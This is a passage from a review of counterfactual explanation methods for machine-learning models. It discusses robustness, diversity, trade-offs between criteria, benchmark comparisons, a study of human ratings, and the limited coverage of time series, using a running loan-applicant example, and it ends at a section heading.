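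Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on a toy data set and on handwritten digits, where a path from a 0 to an 8 passed through gradually changing zeros. The toy results depended on the thresholds the user set. Strict thresholds produced no counterfactual, looser ones produced a good one, and still looser ones produced a bad one.

Checking the density only at the midpoint of a link can also miss gaps on either side. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, defines the cost as an integral along the whole link. Memory is another problem, since the storage for FACE's network can grow with the square of the number of training examples. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) therefore used only a sample of the data when testing FACE.

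A more basic weakness is that each node on the path is a different person, recorded at one moment. A chain of applicants, each earning slightly more than the last, shows that all those incomes exist, but not that anyone moved from one to the next.

### Diversity when preferences are unknown

A bank rarely knows which changes would suit an applicant, so it can offer several. Suppose each option has a 30% chance of suiting Alice. If three options involve different changes, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one suits her is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three are slightly different pay rises, either all of them suit her or none do, so the probability stays near 30%.

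Mothilal and colleagues build diversity into DiCE with a determinant, a single number calculated from a table of similarities. The similarity of two counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + distance), so it is 1 for identical ones and approaches 0 as they move apart. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the table and its determinant are:

K = [1, s; s, 1], det(K) = 1 − s²

Each counterfactual below lists changes to Alice's income, credit score and education that would be just enough to get her the loan in the linear example. Distance is the average difference per feature, as in DiCE.

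| Pair of counterfactuals | Distance | Similarity | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) and (1.7, 0.45, 0) | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

DiCE searches for all the counterfactuals at once. It minimizes their average prediction loss plus 0.5 times their average distance from the original input, minus a determinant that grows as the counterfactuals move apart. For a pair, the determinant can never exceed 1, so pushing two counterfactuals ever farther apart adds little.

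Mothilal and colleagues evaluate diversity by the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals instead of the determinant, so that DiCE isn't scored on the objective it optimizes. But a set with duplicates can have the same average as a set without them. Three counterfactuals that are each 4 units apart have an average distance of 4, and so does a set of two identical counterfactuals and a third 6 units from both. The determinant is about 0.90 for the first set and zero for the second.

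On four data sets, nearly 100% of the counterfactuals DiCE generated for neural networks were valid and distinct, even when it was asked for ten. On one set of loan data, the numerical features of its counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse as those from simpler methods, but the counterfactuals were also farther from the original inputs. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that no method can maximise both diversity and proximity.

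Diversity helps only if the options are usable. In one of DiCE's examples from bail decisions, a person would have got bail if they had been white or if the charge had been less serious. These options are different, but the person could act on neither. The case for diversity rests partly on studies of search engines and recommendation systems, and Mothilal and colleagues present its benefit for counterfactuals as a hypothesis.

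### Four kinds of robustness

Alice's nearest counterfactual, 2 more units of income, puts her exactly on the decision boundary. If she manages only 1.9 units, she is 0.3 points short. If the bank retrains its model and the weight on income falls from 3 to 2.8, the full 2 units give her only 5.6 of the 6 points she needs. A target of 2.2 units would leave enough margin for either the same 0.1-unit shortfall or the retrained model, but not for both.

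Jiang and colleagues separate four kinds of robustness, which researchers had mostly studied independently:

| What varies | What should stay the same | Usual metric | Papers in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank changes its model slightly, for example by retraining it | The counterfactual's prediction | Share of counterfactuals still valid after retraining | 18 |
| Several equally accurate models exist | The counterfactual's validity across the models | Share valid under the other models | 3 |
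| A similar person asks for an explanation | The advice, roughly | Average distance between the two counterfactuals | 5 |
| The person carries out the advice imprecisely | The counterfactual's prediction | How often small random errors undo it | 9 |

Guidotti calls the third kind stability. It is about whether the advice is consistent, while the other three are about whether it works. A method could give Alice and a nearly identical applicant the same advice even if that advice works for neither of them.

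A common way to protect against model changes is to require a higher score than the cut-off. This may not be enough for complex models, because a point can have a high score while its neighbours have low ones. Some methods therefore also require high scores at neighbouring points. Others use an exact solver to check that a counterfactual stays valid for every model whose parameters differ from the current ones by up to a set amount. This check takes more computation, and its guarantee applies only to changes within that limit.

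Robustness of one kind doesn't ensure the others. Jiang and colleagues cite work showing that, even for linear models, robustness to model changes and robustness to imprecise action are separate properties in general. They also found that most papers compared their method with no more than two other robust methods, and that none tested how a lack of robustness affects the people who receive the explanations.

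### Advice in a changing world

Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people's features drift while they carry out the advice. For example, inflation might erode Alice's savings while she studies for a degree. The model's input is still a row of features describing her on the day she applies, so this problem differs from explaining a model whose input is a time series, such as a heart recording.

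They assume a fixed model and a known causal process, and prove results about recourse for individuals and for groups of similar people. If the process is stationary, meaning that its average and variability don't change over time, the best advice for a group stays the best. If hidden factors vary at random, nobody can calculate the optimal advice for an individual at a future date. They also prove that, for any fixed safety margin, some trend eventually eliminates it. Alice's raise of 2.2 units has a margin of 0.2. If inflation reduces her real income by 0.1 units a month, the margin is gone after two months. The proof doesn't show that real trends are this strong.

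De Toni and colleagues then ran simulations based on three data sets: Adult (census data), COMPAS (reoffending) and Loan. They added steady and seasonal trends to the features, learned an approximate causal model from the first 50 time steps, and issued advice at step 50. They compared a new method with existing methods that all had a safety margin. The new method forecasts how each person's features will change and searches for advice that works for the forecasts. The table shows the share of recommendations that worked at steps 50 and 100, using the smaller of the two margins they tested.

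| Data set | Non-causal method | Causal method for groups | Forecasting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99%, then 88% | 98%, then 97% | 98%, then 96% |
| COMPAS | 100%, then 43% | 100%, then 87% | 100%, then 78% |
| Loan | 92%, then 13% | 92%, then 15% | 82%, then 72% |

With the larger margin, the best existing method on the Loan data still worked only 39% of the time at step 100. The forecasting method did better there because its recommendations included income, the feature with the trend, while the other methods left income out. Its 72% is an average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. On COMPAS, it did worse than the causal method for groups because its forecasts underestimated the trend. With perfect forecasts, it outperformed all the others.

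The experiments simulated the trends because suitable records of real applicants over time are rarely public. They therefore show that drift can invalidate advice, but not how often this happens at real lenders. New advice may not solve the problem, since applicants would also need time to follow it.

### Why the criteria conflict

Proximity conflicts with robustness. If a model's score changes smoothly, the nearest counterfactual that gets approved is on the decision boundary, because any point farther inside the approval region could move closer to the original input and still be approved. On the boundary, a small change in the model or in the person's actions can reverse the result.

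Plausible counterfactuals are usually farther from the original input, because typical approved applicants are well inside the approval region. That also tends to make them more robust. Jiang and colleagues cite proofs that plausible counterfactuals are more likely than the nearest ones to stay valid under other equally accurate models, although many still failed in experiments. More robust counterfactuals are usually farther away, but in one comparison several robust methods often found closer counterfactuals than non-robust methods did, presumably because the non-robust methods hadn't found the nearest solution.

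Sparsity and plausibility conflict when features normally change together. Van Looveren and Klaise tested this on breast-cancer data that record the mean, error and worst value of ten properties of cell nuclei. A search that ignored plausibility produced the sparsest counterfactuals. When they steered the search towards real examples of the desired class, average IM1 fell from 2.07 to 0.94, but the search changed more values of the same property. This makes sense because the mean radius should usually rise when the worst radius does. The test used only 19 cases.

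### Weighted sums and undominated options

Most methods handle such conflicts by giving each criterion a weight and minimising the weighted sum. Suppose Alice has four valid options, each scored on its distance from her current situation and its gap to the nearest real cases. Lower scores are better.

| Option | Distance | Gap to real cases | Total with equal weights | Total with 60% of the weight on distance |
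|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

With equal weights, the method returns C. Raising the weight on distance from 50% to 60% changes the result to A, which is much closer but far less realistic. B is a reasonable compromise, but the method would not return it under any choice of weights, because A or C always has a lower total. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) adds that weights are hard to choose when criteria use different scales.

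The alternative is to find every undominated, or Pareto-optimal, option. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Here C dominates D, and Alice could choose among A, B and C.

*Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) presents MOC, a method that treats validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility as four separate objectives. MOC uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidates and keeps the best. The algorithm also favours candidates that differ from the others in their scores and features, as described in *counterfactuals* (2023), a software package that includes MOC. The user gets a varied set of counterfactuals and can weigh the criteria after seeing the options.

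Treating validity as an objective means the search can return points that aren't counterfactuals. The original input, for example, has a distance of zero and changes no features, so no other point can dominate it. The search or the user has to discard such candidates. De Oliveira and colleagues avoid this by strictly requiring validity and plausibility and comparing candidates only on how much they change the input, using measures such as the average change, the largest change and the number of changes.

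Plausibility also has to be part of the search. Suppose an unrealistic option has a distance of 2 and changes one feature, while a realistic one has a distance of 3 and changes two. The unrealistic option dominates the realistic one. A method that finds the undominated options first and then removes the unrealistic ones would discard both, leaving Alice with no options.

An undominated set can still be slow to compute and hard to choose from. The scorecard paper rejects genetic algorithms because they require too much computation, and discusses ranking the criteria instead. A solver optimises the most important criterion, then the next, while allowing the first to get worse only by a set amount. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) also ranks the objectives, but within an evolutionary search. Ranking gives a clearer answer than a large set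 of options, but somebody must again decide what matters most before seeing what the applicant would have to give up. For advice to individuals, a short selection from the undominated set seems better, because the applicant can make that decision.

### Properties that cannot hold together

The conflicts described so far are matters of degree, and some cases may have a counterfactual that does well on every criterion. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* proves that certain other properties can never all hold for every input and model. It defines nine properties, or axioms, and identifies seven combinations that no method can satisfy. Every other combination is achievable, except those that break simple logical links between the axioms.

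No method can meet all three of these criteria: it always returns an explanation, the explanation contains only values that are new to the person, and those values guarantee a different decision for anyone who has them. Suppose a lender approves people who have either a car loan or a mortgage, but refuses those with neither or both. An applicant with neither would be approved if she took out a car loan. But a car loan doesn't guarantee approval, since people who also have a mortgage are refused. A mortgage has the same problem, and having both leads to refusal, so no set of new values would guarantee approval for everyone who has them.

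A method also cannot always give everyone with the same decision the same non-empty explanation while using only values that are new to each of them. The same lender refuses applicants with neither loan and applicants with both. Between them, these applicants already have every possible value, so no value would be new to all of them.

Nearly all existing methods avoid the first impossibility by dropping the general guarantee. They guarantee only that the new values would change the decision for this person if everything else stayed the same. Side effects and drifting features can therefore invalidate a counterfactual that was correct when the bank issued it.

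The paper also describes explanations that identify only which of a person's current values would need to change, because changing them to any other values would alter the decision. If any change to Alice's income would alter the decision, "income" alone would be such an explanation. These explanations are shorter but may not exist.

The axioms don't include sparsity, proximity, plausibility or diversity, which the paper treats as ways to choose among the explanations that a type allows. The theorems therefore don't prove that a close counterfactual must be implausible or fragile. That depends on the model and the data. Actionability is not among the nine axioms either, but the paper notes that a method that requires it may sometimes return no explanation. For example, Alice gets none if the changes she can make are too small to reach the 6 points she needs.

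## Whether good scores mean good explanations

Benchmarks compare many counterfactual methods on the criteria, using the same data and models. The scores show what each method does well, but not whether people find the highest-scoring counterfactuals more useful. That requires tests with people, which are much rarer. So far, the ranking of methods has changed from one benchmark to the next, and most scores have correlated only weakly with people's ratings.

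### Benchmarks up to 2022

Most papers that introduce a method do not test it against earlier ones on benchmark data, according to *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024). In *CARLA* (2021), Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues built a software library to make such tests easier and used it to compare 11 methods. They explained the predictions of a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of three data sets: Adult (census data on income), COMPAS (reoffending) and Give Me Some Credit (borrowers in financial distress).

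No method did best on every measure. Among the methods that treat features as independent, DiCE and the solver by Ustun and colleagues changed the fewest features. CEM, which penalises a mix of L1 and L2 distance, made the smallest changes overall. Growing Spheres was the fastest, at about 0.01 seconds per person. It samples random points at increasing distances from the input until one gets the desired prediction.

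Some of these results look less impressive given the success rates. The solver works only with linear models, so Pawelczyk and colleagues first approximated the neural network with a linear model around each input. The solver then found sparse counterfactuals, but for only 28% of the people with unfavourable predictions in the census data and 7% in the credit data.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested five methods that try to keep counterfactuals close to real data. On average, more of the training examples near these counterfactuals had the desired prediction. However, the methods often changed features that should have stayed fixed. In the census data, each method changed an average of at least 1.2 of these three features (age, sex and race).

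In *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, Mazzine and Martens (2021) tested ten approaches on a much wider range of data, 22 data sets in all, and scored them with nine metrics.

Guidotti used only four data sets, all about individual people, but tested more properties, including stability and discriminative power. The experiments covered seven established methods and several simpler ones, such as changing features at random. For each data set, every method had to explain 100 predictions by a random forest and 100 by a neural network.

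Of the established methods, only DiCE, a brute-force search and a version of Keane and Smyth's method returned at least 80% of the counterfactuals requested. The 2017 method, CEM and Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method produced the most plausible counterfactuals, but in many cases they returned none. Guidotti warns that these failures bias their stability scores. The failures could also make the plausibility scores look better than they should, as they can with average distances.

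Guidotti measured discriminative power by checking how well a very simple classifier could separate nearby cases using only the original input and its counterfactuals. Methods with less plausible counterfactuals scored higher, perhaps because exaggerated examples make the difference between the classes clearer. Guidotti tentatively advises starting with methods that reuse feature values from real cases, because they offered the best compromise between similarity, diversity and plausibility.

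### Good scores for bad advice

One of Guidotti's examples shows that a good score guarantees little about the quality of an explanation. A neural network trained on German credit data rejected a loan application from a 24-year-old who rented a home, had been in a job for less than a year and had a telephone. Guidotti set each method to produce three counterfactuals.

| Method | Some of the changes it proposed |
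|---|---|
| Brute-force search | Have no telephone (returned twice); add a co-applicant |
| CEML, an optimisation toolbox by Artelt | Have no telephone |
| Growing Spheres | Add a co-applicant; add a co-applicant and become unemployed; have no telephone |
| DiCE | Be 35.5 years old, borrow more and take longer to repay, among other changes |

The counterfactual without a telephone is valid and changes only one feature. It also counts as actionable, because Guidotti's list of fixed features for this data set includes age, sex and housing but not telephones or employment. It would therefore do well on three of the main criteria, although few banks would want to give this advice.

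Guidotti suggested that the answers from Growing Spheres were perhaps the best, since they were varied, made few changes and were actionable. Yet one of them requires the applicant to lose their job, a flaw that a reader would notice at once but that none of the metrics would capture.

### Larger benchmarks in 2026

*CEL* compares 14 methods on 18 data sets, 13 of them for classification. All the methods explain the same trained models on the same data splits. Among the methods that explain individual predictions, DiCE changed the fewest features, and CADEX, which adapts a technique for creating adversarial examples, found the closest counterfactuals. PPCEF and C-CHVAE, which both use a model of how the data are distributed, had near-perfect validity and high plausibility.

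PPCEF's plausibility score needs some caution because the method and the benchmark share a technique. PPCEF finds likely counterfactuals with a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates how common each combination of feature values is, and *CEL* also measures plausibility with a normalizing flow. This gives PPCEF the same kind of advantage that a method minimising L1 has when researchers measure distance with L1, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Two of the benchmark's four authors also helped develop PPCEF.

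*CEL* also includes methods that look for one explanation that covers many people. AReS, which seeks a single fixed change for everyone, had a validity of only 17% on the census data. GLANCE, which finds a change for each subgroup, was about as valid as the methods for individuals, although its counterfactuals fitted the data less well. Another subgroup method, T-CREx, produced closer and more plausible counterfactuals than GLANCE, but it rarely succeeded.

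In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) cover 27 methods, four data sets and four types of model. They ran about 200 combinations of these, each on up to 50 people who had received an unfavourable prediction. They also conclude that no method is best overall.

Their results show how much a method's success can depend on the model it explains. For four of the methods, the table gives the share of people for whom each found a valid counterfactual, first with a linear model and then with a neural network.

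| Method | COMPAS | Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 100%, then 74% | 100%, then 70% | 68%, then 44% |
| PROBE, a gradient search that aims for robustness | 100%, then 68% | 100%, then 50% | 100%, then 26% |
| LARR, which searches a simpler local copy of the model | 100%, then 0% | 100%, then 78% | 100%, then 72% |
| CoGS, a method for sparse counterfactuals | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 98% | 100%, then 100% |

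Someone who tested LARR only on linear models would think it always succeeds. Guidotti averaged results across models because the differences were minor, but neither model in that study was linear. The two findings are therefore compatible, and a benchmark needs both linear and nonlinear models to show the problem.

LARR also shows that a method can do best in one test and fail in another. Ahmed and colleagues compared seven methods designed for robustness by generating counterfactuals for a neural network trained on German credit data, then checking them on a network trained on a different version of the data. All of LARR's counterfactuals worked with both networks. With the other six methods, between 34% and 76% of people had a counterfactual that worked with both. On COMPAS, however, LARR found no valid counterfactuals for the neural network.

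When Ahmed and colleagues asked for up to five counterfactuals per person, those from DiCE were about four times as far apart as those from a method called Diverse Dist, but also almost five times as far from the original input. Both methods returned only valid counterfactuals in this test, so the choice between them depends on how much extra distance a person would accept for more varied options.

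The benchmark's five main metrics also don't count broken constraints. Some robust methods, such as ROAR, changed all 7 columns in COMPAS, all 20 in the credit data and all 51 in Adult. These columns include features such as sex and age group, which Ahmed and colleagues list as unchangeable, so the methods seem to have changed these too. Readers can tell from the sparsity score that the advice is impractical, but not that some of it is impossible to follow.

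### Why the rankings disagree

No method is best at everything in any of the benchmarks. In most of them, the 2017 method finds close counterfactuals when it succeeds. Their results differ much more on other properties of individual methods. The table compares results for Adult, except that the *CEL* result covers several data sets, including Adult.

| Method and property | Result in another benchmark | Result in Ahmed and colleagues |
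|---|---|---|
| DiCE: features changed | Among the fewest, in Pawelczyk and colleagues | About 5 with a linear model and 10 with a neural network, while CoGS changed about 1 |
| DiCE: time per person | 0.13 seconds, in Pawelczyk and colleagues | About 5 seconds |
| 2017 method: success with a linear model | 100%, in Pawelczyk and colleagues | 68% |
| C-CHVAE: plausibility compared with DiCE | Higher, in *CEL* | Lower |

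Some of these differences probably come from how the researchers prepared the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues reduced every categorical feature to two values, such as "US" and "non-US", so a change of category counts as one change. Ahmed and colleagues gave each category its own column. Moving from one type of job to another then changes two columns, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1, so the same advice can look less sparse.

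The reversal between C-CHVAE and DiCE may be partly due to different definitions of plausibility. *CEL* estimates how common a counterfactual would be among cases that the model puts in the desired class. Ahmed and colleagues measure its distance from the nearest training examples of any class, so a counterfactual that resembles only refused applicants can still score well.

Metric names can also mislead, because different papers may use the same name for different measures. Pawelczyk and colleagues use "yNN" for the share of neighbouring examples with the same prediction as the counterfactual, where higher is better, but Ahmed and colleagues use it for the average distance to the neighbours, where lower is better.

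A reimplemented method may also behave differently from the original. Ahmed and colleagues tested for this by trying to reproduce published results. For 15 of the 27 methods, they report how many figures came within 15% of the original values. In total, 517 of 725 figures (71%) did. The share ranged from all 32 figures for one method to one of four for Growing Spheres. For FACE, REVISE and the 2017 method, they had no original code or data, so they only checked on small examples that the basic mechanism worked. These three are among the methods researchers most often use for comparison, and their scores may partly reflect choices by whoever reprogrammed them.

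Results also depend on each method's settings. Ahmed and colleagues mostly used the settings from the original publications, because tuning all 27 methods would have taken too much computation. Results on COMPAS varied little when they repeated the tests with different samples of people, so sampling chance is probably not the main reason for the disagreements. A bank could therefore use a published ranking to make a shortlist, but it would still need to test the shortlisted methods on its own model and data.

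### Combining several methods

Since each method does well on different criteria, Stępka and colleagues run several and choose among the resulting counterfactuals. They discard those that are invalid or break the user's constraints, and then remove any that another candidate beats on at least one criterion and matches or beats on the rest. This second step reduced the number of candidates by about 80% in their experiments. They then select the remaining counterfactual closest to an "ideal point", an imaginary option that combines the best available score on each criterion.

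The four options for Alice in the previous section show how this works. After removing D, which C dominates, the remaining options have these distances from her current situation and gaps to real cases:

| Option | Distance | Gap to real cases | Distance from the ideal point (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 4.00 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.16 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3.00 |

The ideal point combines A's distance with C's gap, and C is the closest to it. If the researchers measured the gap in units twice as large, all the gaps would halve and B would be the closest, at 1.80, compared with 2.00 for A and 3.00 for C. The procedure can therefore return a compromise such as B, which no weighted sum of the two scores would select. Researchers don't have to choose weights, but the result depends on how they scale the criteria, so they still have to judge how much each criterion matters.

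Stępka and colleagues select a single counterfactual because research on choice suggests that people decide better with a few alternatives than with many. They also cite user studies in which people preferred counterfactuals that scored well on average across several criteria. If people generally have this preference, a counterfactual that compromises between metrics should also be a good explanation. The most direct test of the link between metrics and people's ratings gives much weaker support for this.

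### How people rated 85 counterfactuals

Liedeker and colleagues recruited 167 people online to rate counterfactuals from three data sets. The models predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belonged to, and whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers chose these topics because people without special training could follow them.

All the counterfactuals came from Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and all were valid. Liedeker and colleagues grouped them by their scores on seven metrics and sampled from every group, so that the final 85 would cover a wide range of scores. Each participant saw 12 of the 85, four from each data set. A table showed the original case beside the counterfactual, with the changes highlighted and a short description. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

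Participants answered five questions on a four-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". They judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. People who answered one question favourably tended to answer the others favourably too, so Liedeker and colleagues also averaged the five answers into a single quality score.

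They compared the ratings with seven metrics. Three are familiar: the number of features changed (sparsity), the L1 distance from the original case (proximity) and the average distance to the five nearest training examples (closeness). The other four are:

- **Diversity** is how independent the changed features are of one another. It applies to a single counterfactual, unlike the usual criterion of the same name.
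- **Oracle score** multiplies the probabilities that two different models give to the desired class.
- **Trust score** compares the distance to examples of the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class.
- **Completeness** is the extent to which the counterfactual changes the features that mattered most to the original prediction.

A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that a metric tracked the ratings perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the combined quality score. At 0.31, it accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1. Results for the separate data sets differed widely:

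| Data set | Metrics with the clearest correlations | Size of these correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Weight categories | Diversity, trust score and completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | None | Weak and not significant |

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred explanations with fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but more comprehensive ones for weight categories. But their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they do not say that they reversed it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, a negative correlation would mean that people gave better ratings to mushroom explanations with more changes. Reversing the scale would not change the strength of the correlations, so this uncertainty affects the conclusions about what people prefer, but not the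 finding that the link is weak overall.

### Whether combining metrics helped

Several metrics that are weak individually might still predict the ratings well together. Liedeker and colleagues tested all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics with five types of predictive model. They measured success by R² on counterfactuals the model had not seen. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the model did no better than always guessing the average rating, and a negative value means it did worse.

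Most models did worse than guessing the average. Mean R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, which did best overall. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the example Liedeker and colleagues describe in detail, 95 of the 127 random forests had a positive R², and the best reached 0.33 with three metrics. Using more than three or four metrics made the predictions worse.

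This is good evidence against using these formulas in place of human ratings. It is much weaker evidence that the metrics contain no useful information, because each model was fitted to only 25 or 30 counterfactuals. With so few examples and up to seven metrics, a model can easily fit chance patterns that don't recur in new cases. However, the best R² of 0.33 is probably too high, because it is the highest of 127 results.

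### How much the weak correlations prove

The study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more, within each data set. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this was enough for their purpose, because a metric would need a strong correlation with human ratings to replace them. That is reasonable, but the study could have missed moderate correlations that would still be useful to someone developing a method. They also calculated 126 correlations for the separate data sets. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of these would be significant by chance even if no metric was related to the ratings.

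The ratings limited how strong the correlations could be. Participants often disagreed, and even the average ratings were only modestly reliable. If half the variation in those averages were noise, a metric that perfectly tracked people's real opinions would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.71. The counterfactuals also received similar scores, with the combined quality score averaging 2.10 on the four-point scale and a standard deviation of 0.22.

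These scores may be similar partly because a single method produced all the counterfactuals, and it was already designed for closeness and plausibility. A metric that fails to rank 85 fairly similar explanations may still identify a terrible one. For example, the number of changed features might not predict whether people prefer two changes or three, but a developer could still use it to detect a method that changes all 51. Testing this would require a study with counterfactuals from several methods, including poor ones.

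### What ratings cannot measure

A more basic limit is that people cannot see everything that makes a counterfactual correct. Suppose Alice receives two explanations, one recommending 2 more units of income and the other 1.9. Only the larger raise gets her the loan, but she can't tell this from reading the explanations and might prefer the smaller one. A computer can check validity by running the counterfactual through the model. Robustness to a specified change in the model should also be tested on models rather than people. Low ratings would not make either property less important.

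High ratings can even be a bad sign, because an explanation that seems right to people need not be faithful to the model. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people who see a strange explanation can't be sure whether the explanation or the model is at fault. For example, most applicants would probably rate the advice to have no telephone as implausible and unsatisfying, but it correctly shows that the network would have approved the loan if that one feature had been different. A developer would want to know this, and a method that replaced this advice with a more sensible-looking counterfactual could hide a flaw in the model.

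Dembinsky and colleagues also cite research showing that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining it carefully. Satisfaction could therefore rise even when understanding does not. According to studies cited by Liedeker and colleagues, counterfactuals can improve comprehension without increasing trust or satisfaction, and the reverse can happen too.

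The weak correlations are a bigger problem for criteria that researchers justify by what people want. If the number of changes has no consistent relationship with how understandable or satisfying people find an explanation, the usual argument for sparsity needs better evidence. Using distance as a stand-in for effort also needs better evidence. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measures are only proxies for what a person could do, and that judging real usefulness often requires human evaluation.

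### Testing understanding and action

Participants in the rating study did not have to act on the explanations. They could not change whether a mushroom was edible, and they were not the patients in the heart-disease data. We can therefore learn little from their ratings about actionability, which Liedeker and colleagues suggest may influence ratings but is not captured by current metrics. The participants were also laypeople, so doctors might judge the medical explanations differently.

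Tests of how well people learn from explanations can give different results from ratings or plausibility metrics. Liedeker and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, in which people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from ones an algorithm had constrained to be plausible. The setting was abstract, so participants could not use real-world knowledge to recognise a realistic case. Plausibility might help more with loans or illnesses, where an impossible combination of features could confuse people or lead to bad advice. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that moving a counterfactual closer to the data always makes it a better explanation.

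They also cite a study by Warren, Keane and Byrne that compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones. Counterfactuals can help people form a richer understanding of a system, but people do not always prefer them to simpler alternatives. Benchmarks compare counterfactual methods only with one another, so even the method with the best scores might be less helpful than a short standard reason for the decision.

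People may judge explanations more consistently than the weak correlations suggest. Liedeker and colleagues describe work by Domnich and others, who found that people's ratings of qualities such as feasibility, trust and completeness help to predict their overall satisfaction. People therefore seem to have fairly stable reasons for liking an explanation, even if current formulas do not capture them. For example, a participant may call a change "feasible" because it fits their idea of an ordinary life, which a formula that counts changed features cannot measure.

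The right test depends on the purpose of the explanation. If a bank wants applicants to understand its model, researchers could show people counterfactuals and ask them to predict the model's decisions in new cases. If the purpose is recourse, they could record whether people choose a workable action, carry it out and get the loan when they reapply. Asking people whether an explanation is satisfying takes much less work than either test, but they can be satisfied with advice that later fails.

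## Why the general surveys said little about time series

Most of the inputs described so far are rows of separate facts about a person, such as income and age. Many models instead take a recording made over time, such as a patient's heart signal or the vibrations of a machine. The general surveys contain little about counterfactuals for such data, and specialised reviews have only recently begun to cover them.

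### A heartbeat as an input

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, write it as

x = (t₁, t₂, …, tₘ)

where m is the number of time points and each t contains d values. If d is 1, the series is univariate. If d is larger, the series is multivariate, and each measured quantity forms its own channel.

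Time-series classification is the task of training a model on labelled series so that it can assign new ones to the right class. Researchers often use ECG5000, a data set of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Each example is labelled with one of five classes and has one channel of 140 time points, so the model receives a list of 140 numbers. The data set provides 500 series for training and 4,500 for testing. Multivariate inputs can be much larger. In one epilepsy data set, each example has three channels of 207 points, or 621 numbers.

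The order of these numbers matters, unlike the order of columns in a table. If the bank moved the age column in front of the income column and retrained its model, Alice's application would contain the same information. But if someone shuffled the 140 values of a heartbeat, they would no longer represent a heartbeat.

A counterfactual for an abnormal heartbeat is a changed series that the same model would put in a different class, such as "normal". Theissler and colleagues also require the change to be minimal and the new series to be plausible. Guidotti, who co-wrote their review, had listed plausibility in the general survey as a desirable property, not as part of the definition. The stricter definition suits time series because most lists of 140 numbers don't resemble a heart recording.

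### Checking the claim of thin coverage

Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, observe that surveys of counterfactual explanations gave time series relatively little attention until recently. They cite three works, but only Guidotti's is a literature review. Keane and Smyth's paper proposes a method, and Pawelczyk and colleagues' paper introduces the CARLA software library, so the lack of time series coverage in those two papers is weak evidence about surveys.

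The general surveys themselves provide better evidence. In 2020, Verma and colleagues listed only image and tabular data sets. Guidotti's table has labels for methods limited to tabular data, images or text, but none for methods limited to time series. It marks some methods as suitable for any type of data, which could include time series. Karimi and colleagues cite a paper on multivariate time series, so coverage was not zero. Schlegel and Seidl's observation therefore holds as they worded it, although two of their three citations do little to support it.

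Theissler and colleagues had made a similar complaint about surveys of explainable AI in general, which they said covered tables, images and text from many angles but did not review time series methods in enough detail. Udo Schlegel co-wrote both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

Schlegel and Seidl don't say why the surveys neglected time series. The dates, authors and contents of the papers suggest four possible reasons, but each involves some inference.

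### Most of the methods came later

The simplest explanation is that few time series methods existed when the general surveys were written. The main table in Schlegel and Seidl lists 26 methods, 17 of them from 2022 or later: six from 2022, four from 2023 and seven from 2024. Two of the nine older ones, the 2017 method and MOC, are general methods that also work on time series. Another two, Latent-CF and CGM, come from papers whose titles don't mention time series.

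That leaves five older methods clearly designed for time series. The table dates TS-Tweaking, TS-CEM and LASTS to 2020, and CoMTE and Native Guide to 2021. Theissler and colleagues describe exactly these five counterfactual methods, which suggests that the list is fairly complete for the period.

The surveys by Verma and colleagues and by Karimi and colleagues cover methods only up to 2020, so neither team could have found more than a few of the five. Even all five would have made up only about 8% of Karimi and colleagues' table.

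Timing is a weaker explanation for the limited coverage of time series in Guidotti's survey. The journal received the survey on 1 April 2021 and accepted it on 18 March 2022, and all five methods had appeared by then. Guidotti knew at least one of them, LASTS, because he had co-written the paper on it.

Before 2022, researchers had built dozens of counterfactual methods for tabular data but few for time series, partly because the wider field of explaining time-series classifiers was young. Theissler and colleagues searched the Scopus database and found that the number of papers in that field began to rise significantly only in 2019.

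### A literature that began with loans

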